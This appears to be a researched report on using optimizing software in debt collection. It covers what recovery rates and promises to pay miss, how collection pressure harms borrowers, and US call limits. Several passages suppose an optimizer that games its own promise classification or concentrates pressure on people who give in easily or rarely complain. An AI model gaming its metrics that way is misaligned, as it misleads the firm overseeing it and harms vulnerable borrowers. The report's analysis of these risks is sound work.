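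The size of the debt matters too. In *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning*, the software clearly improved on the existing rules for customers with installment loans but did less well for those with credit card debts or overdrafts. The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's tendency to prioritize higher-value cases.

### What the tests measured

Fewer calls probably benefit most of the people who no longer receive them, but none of these studies reports a direct measure of borrowers' welfare. Zhou lists repayment behavior as the only primary outcome and lists no secondary outcomes. The abstract of *Adversarial Conservative Alternating Q-Learning for Credit Card Debt Collection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the rise in the recovery rate during live tests at the Bank of Shanghai but not the amount of contact, so the increase could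 have come from more pressure or less.

A few studies measure something closer to the borrower's interests. The reward in the Koç University study depends on the number of days late, and a borrower who catches up sooner may owe less in late fees. The study with conservative Q-learning accounts for lost customers, which partly reflects how people feel about their treatment. Miller and colleagues point out that thousands of New Yorkers avoided having money taken from their accounts or their credit damaged. That is a real reduction in a harmful action, though they infer it from the number of warrants and levies and did not study the taxpayers' finances.

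In the 2018 Dutch trial, the agency collected about €108 per debtor with the software and €92 with the fixed rules. The extra €16 may have come from people who could afford it and avoided legal action by settling early. *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* describes some debtors as "willing, but unable to repay", and some of the money may have come from such people agreeing to a manageable plan during a call. Some may also have come from people who skipped rent to pay.

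## How can recovery rates and promises to pay mislead an optimizer?

A recovery rate rises when collectors help people pay. It also rises when they collect the same money sooner, count payments that borrowers would have made anyway, draw money away from rent or other debts, collect sums that nobody owed, or concentrate on people who give in easily. An optimizer scored only on the rate treats all of these as equally good.

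Researchers have documented some of these problems in collection records. Others are inferences from how firms pay their callers and write their scripts, and a few are still hypothetical. Much of the best evidence comes from the Chinese online lender that Choi and colleagues studied, because it assigned similar borrowers to human and automated callers.

### Two experiments at one lender

The lender makes unsecured loans to about 10 million active users, most of them under 30, and usually charges 24% a year, the legal maximum. The researchers had records of more than 22 million late debts that entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022. The average late payment was 1,128 yuan, or about $160.

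One of the lender's rules created a natural experiment. In nearly all repeat cases where the borrower still owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less in principal, software handled the debt for as long as it stayed unpaid. Above 300 yuan, human callers took over by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so if repayment jumps at 300 yuan, the type of caller is the likely reason. In a sample of about a million debts of 100 to 500 yuan, the researchers found no jump at 300 yuan in borrowers' age, sex, education or credit score.

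The other experiment was deliberate. Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these from the start. Software made the calls for the other half on days 2 to 5, and human callers took over on day 6. The experiment covered 147,424 debts.

The table shows how much of the overdue amount the lender had collected by each day, with later payments discounted.

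| Days late | Just under 300 yuan: software throughout | Just over 300 yuan: people by day 6 | Larger debts: software, then people | Larger debts: people throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 90 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

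For debts near the 300-yuan threshold, the gap peaked at about nine percentage points after a month and was still about five points after a year. For larger debts, it reached 12 points on day 5, shrank to two points by day 10 and to less than one point by day 30, and barely changed after that.

The comparison at the 300-yuan line probably understates how far the software lagged in the first few days, because software also made the early calls on about 80% of the debts just above the line. It also compares two whole methods of collecting, which differed in more than whether a person or software made the calls. The recovery rate doesn't show these other differences. During the first 25 days, human callers phoned two to four times as often as the software did. By day 15, about a third of the calls on debts just above the line went to borrowers' "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues,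 compared with 2% just below it. The software kept calling almost twice a day for nearly a year over debts of about $42.

Lower repayment does not directly measure harm to borrowers. A borrower who never repays keeps the money, but after 90 days the lender reports the default to credit agencies and stops lending to them. Repaying avoids this but may leave the borrower without enough money for other expenses. The lender's records cover loans, calls and payments, but not what borrowers spent or owed to others. The automated callers were scripted systems from 2021 and 2022 with an obviously synthetic voice, so their results are weak evidence of how a current language model would perform.

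### When the counting stops

Measuring repayment over a short period can change which caller looks better, and by how much. Five days after the due date, borrowers whom software called first had paid 24% less than those whom people called throughout. After a year, they had paid only about 1% less. Once the researchers subtracted callers' salaries, this one-year difference was no longer statistically clear if every debt counted equally, but it remained if larger debts counted for more. A firm that judged its callers on day 5 would therefore see a large advantage for human callers, although most of it was gone by day 10.

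When human callers first called borrowers on a weekend, the borrowers paid 1.5 percentage points less that day than those first called on a weekday. The gap was no longer statistically significant by day 5 and was zero by day 6. An optimizer that counted only first-day payments would move calls to weekdays, which would not increase the total collected.

A short measurement period can also hide lasting effects. Among borrowers in the randomized test who still had payments to make, 62.7% of those first called by software missed the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those called only by people. The gap lasted through all of the next 12 payments and was 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth. A 30-day recovery rate on the original debt excludes all of these missed payments.

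Choi and colleagues interpret the later missed payments as a sign that automated calls alienate borrowers, but the lender's rules allow another explanation. Borrowers who fell behind again usually got the same type of caller first as before, so those in the software group could have learned that a missed payment would bring a few days of calls that were easy to ignore.

These results show how a short time horizon distorts a comparison between callers. An optimizer would probably act on this distortion because it ranks actions by their scores, though this is an inference.

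### Payments that were already coming

A caller at the Chinese lender gets credit when a borrower promises to pay and then pays on time, even if the call made no difference. According to the company's own research, its productive callers most often choose whom to call by checking when each borrower last logged in to its app. A borrower who has just logged in may be about to pay anyway. The same research found that skill in choosing cases explained little of the difference between callers, so this habit probably did not distort their results much.

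A software upgrade gives clearer evidence. In autumn 2021, the lender randomly assigned borrowers to old and new versions of its automated caller. By day 5, the best version had collected three percentage points more than the oldest. Human callers then took over both groups, and by day 10 the advantage had disappeared. The better software had mostly collected money that human callers would have collected a few days later. The upgrade may still save on wages, but it would be wrong to credit it with three points of extra recovery.

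The usual remedy is to estimate how much each call increases repayment, a method known as uplift modeling. Sołtys and Jaroszewicz (2018) explain in *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* that this requires data on two groups, one that received the action and one that did not. Neither experiment at the Chinese lender included borrowers who received no calls. The study therefore shows how much more human callers collected than software did, but not how much either added to what borrowers would have paid without a call.

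The way developers write the score can also credit the wrong action. In the simulator built by Prado and colleagues, home visits ranked last under a score that applied the firm's first discount even if the debtor ignored that offer and accepted a different one months later. Suppose a debtor owes $1,000 and ignores a first offer of either 27.5% off during a home visit or 12.5% off by text, then accepts the same later offer in both cases six months on. The firm receives the same cash either way, but the score records $725 for the visit and $875 for the text. In one set of runs, visits brought in about $226 per decision and texts $209, yet the score put texts well ahead.

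### Where the money comes from

Collectors can also raise the recovery rate by pushing borrowers to get the money elsewhere. In one sample call from the Chinese lender, a borrower who was three days late on a bill of about 3,272 yuan offered to pay on the 15th, when her salary arrived. The automated caller said it could not wait until payday and told her to ask family and friends for money.

The lender had little to lose by waiting if the borrower paid. It charges late fees of 0.1% a day as well as interest, so if payday was ten days away, she would have owed about 33 yuan more in fees and 22 yuan more in interest. At the researchers' 24% discount rate, the delay would have cost the lender only about 22 yuan. A payment certain to arrive on payday would therefore have been worth slightly more than an immediate one. Pressing her to borrow made financial sense if the lender doubted that she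 would pay, or if it judged its callers by how much they collected that day.

These calls show borrowers being pressured to find money elsewhere, but not how many did so or what harm it caused them, so the claim that this lender's borrowers diverted money is an inference.

*Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) found a similar shift outside debt collection. In a Brazilian experiment, reminders about upcoming credit card payments cut late-payment fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees on checking accounts by 9%. Users with a history of overdrafts paid 5% more in fees overall, while other users saved 15%. A card company that saw only its own accounts would have recorded an improvement. The reminders came from a financial management platform before the payments were due, so the experiment does not show how often collection calls have the same effect.

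Recovery can also include money that people did not owe. Complaints to the CFPB document attempts to collect disputed debts, but it is an inference that some people pay them.

The Chinese lender's scripts did little to catch mistakes during the call. When a borrower denied having a debt, the software repeated the company's name and said the debt was overdue. When a borrower claimed to have paid already, it cited the balance on record, said the company would double-check, and suggested looking at the app. The software didn't offer in either sample reply to stop the calls until someone had checked.

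The effect on an optimizer depends on the exact measure. Suppose a firm is trying to collect 1,000 debts of €100 each, and 50 of them are mistakes. It collects €28,500 on the 950 valid debts and another €1,000 from ten people who pay mistaken claims to be left alone:

| | Money collected | Total claimed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pursues every claim | €29,500 | €100,000 | 29.5% |
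| The firm first closes the 50 mistaken claims | €28,500 | €95,000 | 30.0% |

Closing the mistaken claims lowers the amount collected but raises the recovery rate. If people paid mistaken claims more often than valid ones, closing them would lower both. This hypothetical case shows that a firm can create or remove a reason to correct its records just by changing the measure it optimizes.

### People who give way

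An optimizer that targets the borrowers who respond most to a call may select both people who are easy to help, such as those who have forgotten a bill, and people who are easy to frighten.

At the Chinese lender, human callers' long-run advantage over software in collecting small debts was greatest among borrowers with the lowest credit scores and fell to about two percentage points among those with the highest. The researchers suggest that borrowers with good credit mainly need a reminder, which software can provide, while others find repayment harder and need more persuasion. If so, an optimizer that assigned its most persuasive callers wherever they brought in the most extra money would assign them to the people who found it hardest to pay. This is an inference, because the lender did not use such a system in the experiment.

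Calls to relatives and colleagues may also have increased early payments. Before April 2022, human callers contacted these people far more often by day 4 than the software did. From April, the lender stopped all such calls before day 5. The gap between human callers and the software in money collected through day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 percentage points. Other changes at the time may have contributed, but Choi and colleagues conclude that calling emergency contacts is an effective way to collect.

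Liao, Wang and Zhou, however, estimated that a related practice, using borrowers' contact data without permission, raised the default rate. Both findings could be right if involving other people brings in money in the first few days but makes borrowers less willing to repay later. An optimizer with a four-day horizon would then use the tactic, while one that counted repayments over the whole loan might not.

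Simulations suggest that the people who should be most cautious about agreeing to a repayment plan may agree most readily. In *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated with simulated debtors. Those classed as "helpless" agreed to a plan 80% of the time, compared with 65% overall, and their plans were less sustainable. None of this evidence comes from working software that had learned to single out such people, so that risk remains hypothetical.

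### From conversations to kept promises

Promises to pay arrive sooner than money, which makes them a tempting target for software that needs quick feedback. But a promise is only one step toward a payment. Some calls lead to a conversation, some conversations end in a promise, and borrowers keep some of those promises. A script that does better at one step can do worse at the next. These invented results are for three scripts, each used in 100 conversations:

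| Script | Promises | Share kept | Payments from promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| B | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| C | 10 | 90% | 9 |

In the earlier example of two scripts, an optimizer told to maximize promises picks script A, which brings in four fewer payments than script B and leaves three times as many broken promises. Maximizing the share of promises kept is worse, because the optimizer then chooses script C, which asks for a promise only when the borrower is almost certain to pay. Maximizing the number of promises kept leads it to choose script B, but that number does not show how many of the 28 people who kept their promises would have paid without a call.

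Borrowers can break promises they made sincerely. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. On average, borrowers gave themselves a 92% chance of repaying and getting their valuables back, but 44% of loans on the standard terms ended in default. Credit card borrowers may judge their chances better, but a collector who records every confident "yes" as expected income can still badly overestimate how much will be repaid.

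The same trial shows that loan terms that help borrowers can reduce a lender's profit. Requiring three monthly payments, with a small fee for late ones, cut defaults by 17.5% and borrowers' costs by 19%. It also cut the lender's estimated profit by 12% to 19% per borrower, because a pawnshop keeps the valuables when a borrower defaults. An optimizer scored on profit alone would not have offered the monthly plan.

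At the Chinese lender, human callers obtained more promises to pay than software did, and borrowers kept more of them. The figures below cover each borrower's first answered call in the randomized test on day 2, the first day of calling.

| Out of 100 borrowers who answered | Software called | A person called |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to pay | 44 | 65 |
| Promised, and paid that day | 15 | 35 |
| Did not promise, but paid that day | 12 | 10 |
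| Paid that day in total | 27 | 45 |

The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points higher with human callers than with software. Of the borrowers who made a promise to a human caller, 54% paid at least something that day, compared with 34% of those who made a promise to the software. The 54% figure probably understates how many borrowers kept their promises to human callers, because those callers could record a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the software counted only promises to pay the same day.

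In this case, targeting promises would have favored the callers who also collected more money. Promises can be a useful proxy when the callers who get more promises also get more reliable ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may feel less binding. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a person and made none. With software, the difference was 13 points. However, people who already intend to pay are probably more willing to promise, so neither figure measures the effect of the promise itself.

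Promises were a much poorer guide for comparing versions of the software. The version that collected three points more than the oldest version by day 5 also recorded 11 to 12 points more promises, but by day 10 it had collected no more money than the oldest. The next version recorded 8 to 11 points fewer promises, yet the amount collected by day 5 hardly changed. A firm choosing between these two versions by counting promises would have strongly preferred the earlier one without a clear financial reason.

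The software itself classified whether each call had ended in a promise, which may account for some of these swings. To check this, a research assistant read 200 transcripts without knowing how the software had classified them. The assistant found a promise in 84 of the 100 calls that the software had counted as promises and in 5 of the 100 that it had not. Based on this, the researchers estimate that the software overstated its promise rate by about four percentage points.

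One sample call shows how weak an apparent agreement could be. The borrower said he had no money, then that he could not pay that day. When asked a third time, he said "uh-huh". The software ended the call by warning him what would happen if he did not pay "within the agreed time".

Even an accurate count can improve while the outcome it is meant to track does not. In a credit card experiment reported in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues made it harder to see the option of automatically paying exactly the minimum each month. After six months, the share of cardholders who paid only the minimum had fallen by 23%. However, cardholders' debt did not fall significantly, and they missed more payments because fewer of them had set up automatic payments.

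### False promises and a 300-yuan fine

Human callers at the Chinese lender could keep a case for an extra day, or up to three extra days in later stages, by recording a promise to pay. This gave them a reason to invent promises. The fine for each false record was 300 yuan, far more than a caller would usually gain. On days 2 to 10, performance pay was about 0.5% of the money collected, so a caller earned about 6 yuan from an average late payment of 1,128 yuan. At that rate, a false record would be worth the risk only if the chance of being caught was below 2%. However, the real pay scheme was not a flat percentage, so some payments may have been worth considerably more to a caller than others.

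This shows that human callers had an incentive to game the promise count and that their employer tried to stop them. Choi and colleagues do not report the number of false records, so it does not show how often callers gamed the count. False records probably do not explain the human callers' better results, because invented promises would tend to lower the share of promises that borrowers kept, and that share was higher for human callers than for software.

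The study provides much less evidence about gaming by software. The automated callers had no salary and gained nothing by keeping a case. They tried to obtain promises, but they followed prepared scripts, and the study does not describe anyone training them to increase the number of promises. A failure to understand some replies better explains their four-point overcount.

An optimizer that chose its own words and also classified the replies could learn to exploit such errors. If a vague "uh-huh" counted as much as a firm commitment, the software would favor whichever was easier to get. This is still hypothetical, but the lender's existing fine, which deters human callers, would not prevent it, because an optimizer would change its behavior only if false promises lowered its score.

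## What does collection pressure do to people who owe?

A collector's records usually end with the payment, which a recovery rate would count as a success. *How Do Consumers Fare When Dealing with Debt Collectors* (Cheng, Severino and colleagues, 2021) linked court records to credit reports to find out what happened to borrowers afterwards. It found that people who settled with a collector out of court got into more financial trouble than they would have if the case had gone ahead.

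### Settling out of court

Cheng, Severino and Townsend (2019) studied lawsuits that collectors filed in Missouri between 2007 and 2014. The detailed figures here come from a draft circulated before publication, so the final ones may differ. In a simple comparison, borrowers who settled were about five percentage points less likely to file for bankruptcy in the following year. But they also had higher credit scores to begin with, so they might have done better anyway.

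Some Missouri courts assign cases to judges at random, which helps to solve this problem. Only some judges routinely ask both sides to try to reach a deal before the hearing, so similar borrowers can have different chances of settling just because they drew different judges. The researchers used these differences to estimate the effect of settling in 82,218 cases before 43 judges, allowing for how often each judge ruled against borrowers.

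| Within a year of the case ending | Typical rate | Estimated increase from settling |
|---|---|---|
| Behind on a debt | 53% | 13 percentage points |
| Bankruptcy | 7% | 11 percentage points |
| Foreclosure | 3% | 4 percentage points |

The evidence is strong for bankruptcy and foreclosure but weaker for falling behind in the first year. Settling did not make it easier to get credit later.

The likely explanation is that settlements take a lot of cash at once. The alternative for most borrowers is garnishment, in which an employer sends part of a worker's pay to the creditor. In separate records from a large national collector, settlements recovered 84% of the debt on average and garnishments 43%. The collector received 73% of the settlement money within the first month, compared with 7% of the garnishment money. At those averages, someone who settles a $4,000 debt pays about $3,360, including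 $2,450 in the first month. Garnishment takes about $1,720, including $120 in the first month.

An optimizer scored on recovery would therefore favor settlements, especially over a short horizon. This is an inference, because people, not algorithms, negotiated these deals. Part of the gap in recovery may also exist because borrowers who settle tend to have more money.

Some people who settled may have valued avoiding the stress or stigma of garnishment, so Cheng and colleagues do not conclude that settling left people worse off overall. Others seem to have misjudged the choice. In a survey for the published version, people generally overestimated what they would pay through the courts, and settling did more damage to those who knew less about finance. A collector negotiating a settlement has little reason to correct that overestimate.

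The result may not hold everywhere. Missouri limits garnishment to 10% of disposable income, while the federal limit is 25%, so borrowers who lose in court could run out of cash much faster in some other states. The estimates also apply only to people a collector had sued and whose decision to settle depended on the judge.

*Wage Garnishment in the United States* (DeFusco, Enriquez and Yellen, 2022) used records from a payroll company that pays about a fifth of US private-sector workers. In 2019, creditors were garnishing the wages of more than one worker in 100. The average garnishment lasted five months and took about 11% of gross pay. Workers were more likely to leave or lose their jobs after garnishment began, though the garnishment may not have been the cause.

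More borrowers may soon face this choice, because suing has become cheaper. Debt buyers can now profit from cases over smaller balances, the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom said in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026). Lower costs make more lawsuits worthwhile, just as they do with calls. In four states with data, one company filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

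### When the debt disappears

*The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized trials of canceling debts, which ends their collection. The researchers worked with a charity that buys medical debts and forgives them. In the first trial, the charity canceled the bills of 14,377 people just as a hospital company was about to sell those bills to a collector. The collector pursued another 61,496 people as usual, mainly by letter and phone. The second trial covered about 137,000 people with older debts, half of whom had their debts canceled.

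Debt relief had no average effect on the number of overdue accounts in either trial. It raised credit scores by 3.4 points among people whose debts the collector had been reporting to credit bureaus. In the first trial, it also made people slightly more likely to leave another medical bill unpaid.

These findings are consistent with those from Missouri. The charity paid 5.5 cents per dollar of debt in the first trial and less than a cent in the second, which suggests that collectors expected little money from these people. Canceling a bill that someone was never going to pay gives them no extra cash. The Missouri borrowers who settled, however, typically had to find a large sum quickly. Together, the studies suggest that much of the financial damage comes from payments people cannot afford, and less from having an account in collection.

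### What people say about being contacted

The best national data on debt-collection contact in the United States are now more than a decade old. The CFPB's *Consumer Experiences with Debt Collection* (2017) reports on a questionnaire sent to 10,876 people in late 2014 and early 2015, of whom 2,132 replied. The agency drew the sample from credit records, included extra people with recent overdue debts, and weighted the answers to represent everyone with a credit report.

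Thirty-two percent of people had heard from a creditor or collector about an overdue debt in the previous year. The CFPB asked them how often the most recent one usually tried to reach them, including failed attempts they knew about.

| Usual number of attempts per week | Share of people contacted | Share of this group who said it was too often |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one | 33% | 22% |
| One to three | 30% | 74% |
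| Four to seven | 20% | 88% |
| Eight or more | 17% | 91% |

Most of the increase in dissatisfaction occurs at low contact frequencies. If frequency itself explains the pattern, cutting attempts from eight a week to five would satisfy hardly anyone, while cutting them from two a week to two a month would satisfy many people. But the groups of borrowers also differ in other ways, including how much trouble they were in.

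People with several debts were less tolerant of the same amount of contact. Among people whose most recent collector tried to reach them less than once a week, 12% of those with one debt said this was too often, compared with 29% of those with more than one. The CFPB suggests that people with more debts were reacting to the total calls from all their collectors. A firm that optimizes its own schedule does not see that total, so five firms could each follow a restrained contact policy and the borrower could still get calls every day.

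Of those contacted, 27% reported a threat, with rates of 28% for outside collectors and 16% for original creditors. In announcing the results, the CFPB described these people as having "felt threatened", so some may have been reacting to tone or to an accurate warning about a lawsuit. Calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. were reported by 36%.

Of the 42% who had asked a creditor or collector to stop contacting them, only a quarter said the contact stopped. Most had asked by phone or in person, and US law generally requires collectors to stop only after a written request, so many of the firms that continued may have acted legally. Limits on how often collectors may call have changed since then.

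### What complaints leave out

Complaint figures are more recent but harder to interpret. The CFPB received about 109,900 debt collection complaints in 2023, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB releases annual report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* (2025), and about 207,800 in 2024. The number reached 387,400 in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

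Complaints can rise three and a half times in two years without collectors becoming that much harsher. The CFPB says a main reason for the increase in 2025 was that more people complained about unfamiliar debts on their credit reports. It also says that credit repair companies, social media advice and AI tools have increased complaints about credit reports. They could have increased complaints about collection too.

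Complaints capture only a small part of people's bad experiences with debt collection. The CFPB estimated from its survey that collectors and creditors contacted more than 70 million Americans in a year, according to the trade news site insideARM. If 27% of them felt threatened, that is about 19 million people. Even the record number of complaints in 2025, which covered every aspect of collection, equals about 2% of those 19 million.

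Many people do not object to the collector, even when they think the debt is wrong. In the survey, 53% of those contacted said that at least one debt was not theirs, belonged to a relative or was for the wrong amount, but only 27% had disputed a debt. Someone who pays to end the calls may see no point in complaining. An optimizer that subtracted points for complaints would therefore miss most of the harm, and it could raise its score by concentrating pressure on people who rarely complain.

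### Pressure through family and colleagues

Collectors can also reach borrowers through other people. In the CFPB survey, 27% of those whose latest contact was with an outside collector said it had contacted someone other than their spouse, co-signer or attorney. The figure for original creditors was 20%. Some of these calls may only have been made to find a current phone number, but 65% of people with a debt in collection said it was very important that nobody else see or hear a collector's message.

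The practice can go much further in app-based lending, where a lender may have the borrower's contact list and, like the Chinese lender, call their parents and colleagues. In their studies, Choi, Liao, Yang and their colleagues examined repayment but did not ask borrowers how such pressure affected their friendships, marriages or jobs. The closest evidence is the rise in defaults that *Angry Borrowers* interprets as retaliation. Borrowers angry enough to stop paying presumably felt some harm, but the lender would record those who paid out of shame as successes.

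Collection pressure also harms the relatives and colleagues whom collectors contact, even though they owe nothing. They may take several calls or pay the debt themselves to protect the borrower. A measure of harm that covers only borrowers would leave them out. Some people complain to the CFPB that collectors keep contacting their families after being told to stop, but the agency's annual report does not count these cases separately.

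### Anxiety, depression and suicide

People who receive more contact from creditors report worse mental health. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity, commissioned a poll of 2,069 UK adults and presents the results in *50% of those behind on payments say they’ve had suicidal thoughts* (2023). Among people behind on credit payments, 49% felt harassed by the amount of contact. Of those who received five or more phone calls a month, 91% said contact from lenders had harmed their mental health, compared with 57% of those who received fewer.

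Only about 200 of those polled were behind on payments, so these comparisons involve few people. The charity also reports that 86% of people who received at least five letters or emails a month felt harassed, compared with 47% of those who received fewer. If these percentages and the overall 49% describe the same 200 people, only about ten received five or more a month. People who are further behind probably hear from creditors more often and have more to worry about, so contact may not explain the whole difference.

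Half of those behind on payments said they had had suicidal thoughts or feelings because of rising costs, but they were not necessarily blaming creditors. In a separate survey of 264 people with mental health problems, some said frequent contact from creditors had contributed to such feelings. Their accounts are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't show how common it is.

Rojas (2021), in *Financial indebtedness and suicide*, used population records to follow 180,842 people in Sweden after the national enforcement agency registered a debt against them. Within a year, about 62 per 100,000 had died by suicide, compared with about 16 per 100,000 in a matched sample of the population. The odds were still 2.5 times as high after Rojas adjusted for earlier mental illness, unemployment, education and other differences.

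The agency registers a debt only after an attempt to enforce it has failed. Everyone in the indebted group therefore had both an unpaid debt and an agency trying to collect it, and the study cannot separate their effects. In a follow-up by Rojas (2022), *Status of Debtor Registration at an Enforcement Authority*, the odds of a nonfatal suicide attempt were about twice as high among people whose debts were still active as among those whose debts were not. The follow-up has the same limitation, because clearing a debt also ends its collection. People who manage to clear a debt also probably differ from those who cannot.

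A third event, such as losing a job, may also cause both the debt and the distress. *Debt Burden of Job Loss in a Nordic Welfare State* compares Finnish workers who lost their jobs in plant closures and mass layoffs with similar workers who did not. Those who lost their jobs were 5% more likely to have debts under enforcement that year and 16% more likely four years later. Rojas adjusted for unemployment in the previous calendar year, which would miss a job lost shortly before the debt reached the register.

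Owing money alone does not seem to explain the distress. In a UK survey reported in *Perceived manageability of debt and mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 14.6% of people with easily manageable debt had anxiety, compared with 12.0% of people with no debt, a difference that could be due to chance after adjustment. Among people with some problems managing their debt, 34% had anxiety. The survey helps separate the effect of debt from that of hardship, but it can't show how much of the distress comes from collection, because collectors mostly contact people who are struggling to pay.

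The medical debt trials come closer to testing cause and effect. Kluender and colleagues surveyed 2,888 people from the first trial. Depression was 3.2 percentage points higher among people who received debt relief than among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The results make an average improvement of more than 0.6 points unlikely, while the median expert the researchers consulted had expected an improvement of seven points. Anxiety and stress did not improve either. In national data, by contrast, people with medical debt in collection are almost twice as likely to be depressed as people without it.

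This trial is good evidence against assuming that the strong links in surveys show the effect of collection. But the relief came about 15 months after the medical treatment, many people had other debts in collection, and only about a quarter of those who received relief remembered having any medical debt forgiven. The trial also involved ordinary American collection by letters and calls, so it is weak evidence about the effects of five calls a day or calls to a borrower's parents.

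To isolate the effect of contact, researchers have to leave the debt in place and vary only the calls. The Dutch trials did this but did not report borrowers' health.

### When contact helps

Some contact can help borrowers. A reminder from the lender can help someone who has forgotten a bill avoid a late fee, and someone who has lost income may not know that a hardship program exists. In the CFPB survey, 78% of people whom the collector tried to reach less than once a week did not say it was too often. Most respondents also wanted voicemails to include the caller's name and the purpose of the call, despite their concern for privacy.

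Many of the contacts they received could have been more useful. Only 53% said the creditor or collector had offered options for paying, and 49% said it had answered their questions clearly and accurately. Original creditors did better than outside collectors on both measures. An optimizer that counts calls would treat a call that explains a payment plan the same as one that only repeats a demand.

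The best direct evidence for reminders is the Brazilian experiment described earlier, where reminders lowered total fees except among people with a history of overdrafts. A reminder therefore helps most when the borrower has the money and has only forgotten to pay.

For people who do not have the money, the size and timing of payments may matter more than the message. In Missouri, borrowers fared better under the court process, where garnishment took a limited share of each paycheck, than after a settlement that took most of the money at once. In the Mexican pawnshop trial, monthly payments reduced defaults and borrowers' costs. Kluender and colleagues also cite research on mortgages in which lowering immediate payments prevented more defaults than reducing the amount owed.

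Credit card debt may be different. In another study they cite, lower monthly payments did not improve borrowers' finances or employment, but lower interest did. None of these studies tested moving a due date to payday, which the borrower in the Chinese lender's sample call asked for. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect.

It is also uncertain how much contact is helpful. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute suggests that contact becomes harmful at around five letters and emails a month from all creditors combined. That estimate comes from a comparison in which the group receiving more contact may include only ten people, and the charity says a regulator with better data should find the real limit.

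### What a lender could find out

Lenders already hold some of the information needed to detect harm, and they could obtain more from other firms or from borrowers.

| Effect on the borrower | Where it could show up |
|---|---|
| Frequent calls, late-night calls, ignored requests to stop | The lender's contact log |
| Calls to relatives or colleagues | The contact log, if it records who answered |
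| Later missed payments to the same lender | The lender's own accounts |
| Missed payments to others, bankruptcy, foreclosure | Credit reports |
| Overdrafts or rent paid late after a debt payment | Bank records, with the borrower's permission |
| Skipped meals, informal loans from family, anxiety, shame | Usually only the borrower's own account |

In *Debts and despair*, the report behind the UK poll, Murray and Bond call on financial firms to review how often they contact customers in arrears, with the aim of contacting them less. This first step costs little. UK lenders can also use credit reference data to see whether a customer is behind on payments to other firms, but in 2023 the regulator did not require them to check.

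Even with better records, lenders would need a fair comparison to tell how a tactic affects borrowers. In Missouri, the raw data showed people who settled doing better than those who did not, but a comparison based on the random assignment of judges showed that settling left people worse off. A lender that linked its accounts to credit reports without a holdout group could conclude that its most damaging tactic helped borrowers.

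Some harms are too rare for one lender to measure. The first Swedish study included more than 1.1 million people and 258 deaths by suicide. A lender with 10,000 borrowers who had the same suicide rate as the study's indebted group would expect about six such deaths in a year, too few to show whether a new contact policy had changed the risk.

Other harms depend on why someone paid, which payment records don't show. In its survey, the CFPB asked people who had paid a debt to choose their main reason from a list that included thinking it was the right thing to do, wanting the calls to stop, wanting the collector to leave friends and co-workers alone, and fearing the loss of a job. It also asked how sure they were that the debt was theirs. A lender could ask its own borrowers the same questions, but people in financial difficulty are less likely to answer. In the CFPB survey, 15% of people with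 a newly overdue loan or collection account responded, compared with 30% of everyone else.

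## What do limits on calls prevent, and what do they leave open?

Lenders find it hard to measure how much harm collection does, but anyone with a call log can count calls. A regulator can therefore limit calls without first determining how much each one harms a borrower. The main US example is Regulation F, which the CFPB issued in 2020 under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a 1977 law against abusive collection. The regulation took effect on November 30, 2021.

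The regulation covers outside collectors but generally not lenders that collect their own loans, so it leaves out the in-house callers who handle many debts in the first months. Some lenders face a similar limit for other reasons. Capital One, for example, may not call California cardholders more than seven times about one account in any seven days, according to terms reproduced by the law firm Severson & Werson.

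### Seven calls in seven days

The 1977 law bans repeated calls made with intent to annoy, abuse or harass, but gives no number. Regulation F adds one. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, the law presumes that a collector's call frequency is acceptable if the collector meets two conditions:

- It calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times in seven consecutive days.
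- After a phone conversation about that debt, it waits a week before calling again. The day of the conversation counts as the first day, so a collector who speaks to a borrower on Friday, August 14, can next call on Friday, August 21.

If the collector breaks either condition, the law presumes a violation. The CFPB says these presumptions are not a "limit" or "cap" (Collection Advisor, *CFPB Does Not Impose Cap on Call Frequency Clarified by CFPB*), but a firm that wants to avoid lawsuits has good reason to program them as a cap.

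The official commentary explains which attempts count:

| Attempt | Counts toward the seven? |
|---|---|
| The phone rings and nobody answers | Yes |
| The call reaches voicemail, even if the collector leaves no message | Yes |
| A "ringless" voicemail arrives without a call | Yes |
| The line is busy or out of service | No |
| The collector learns that week that the number belongs to someone else | No |
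| The borrower agreed to more calls within the past seven days | No |
| A text or email | No |

The exception for consent is wide. In one of the CFPB's examples, a borrower emails on a Thursday to ask about repayment options and gives a number to call. The collector makes eight unanswered calls between Monday and Wednesday, and none of them counts toward the limit. The consent lasts up to a week and ends sooner if the two speak.

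A collector can also call once a day indefinitely, or 365 times a year about one debt, and stay within the presumption as long as nobody picks up. A borrower who answers and talks gets six full days without another call about that debt.

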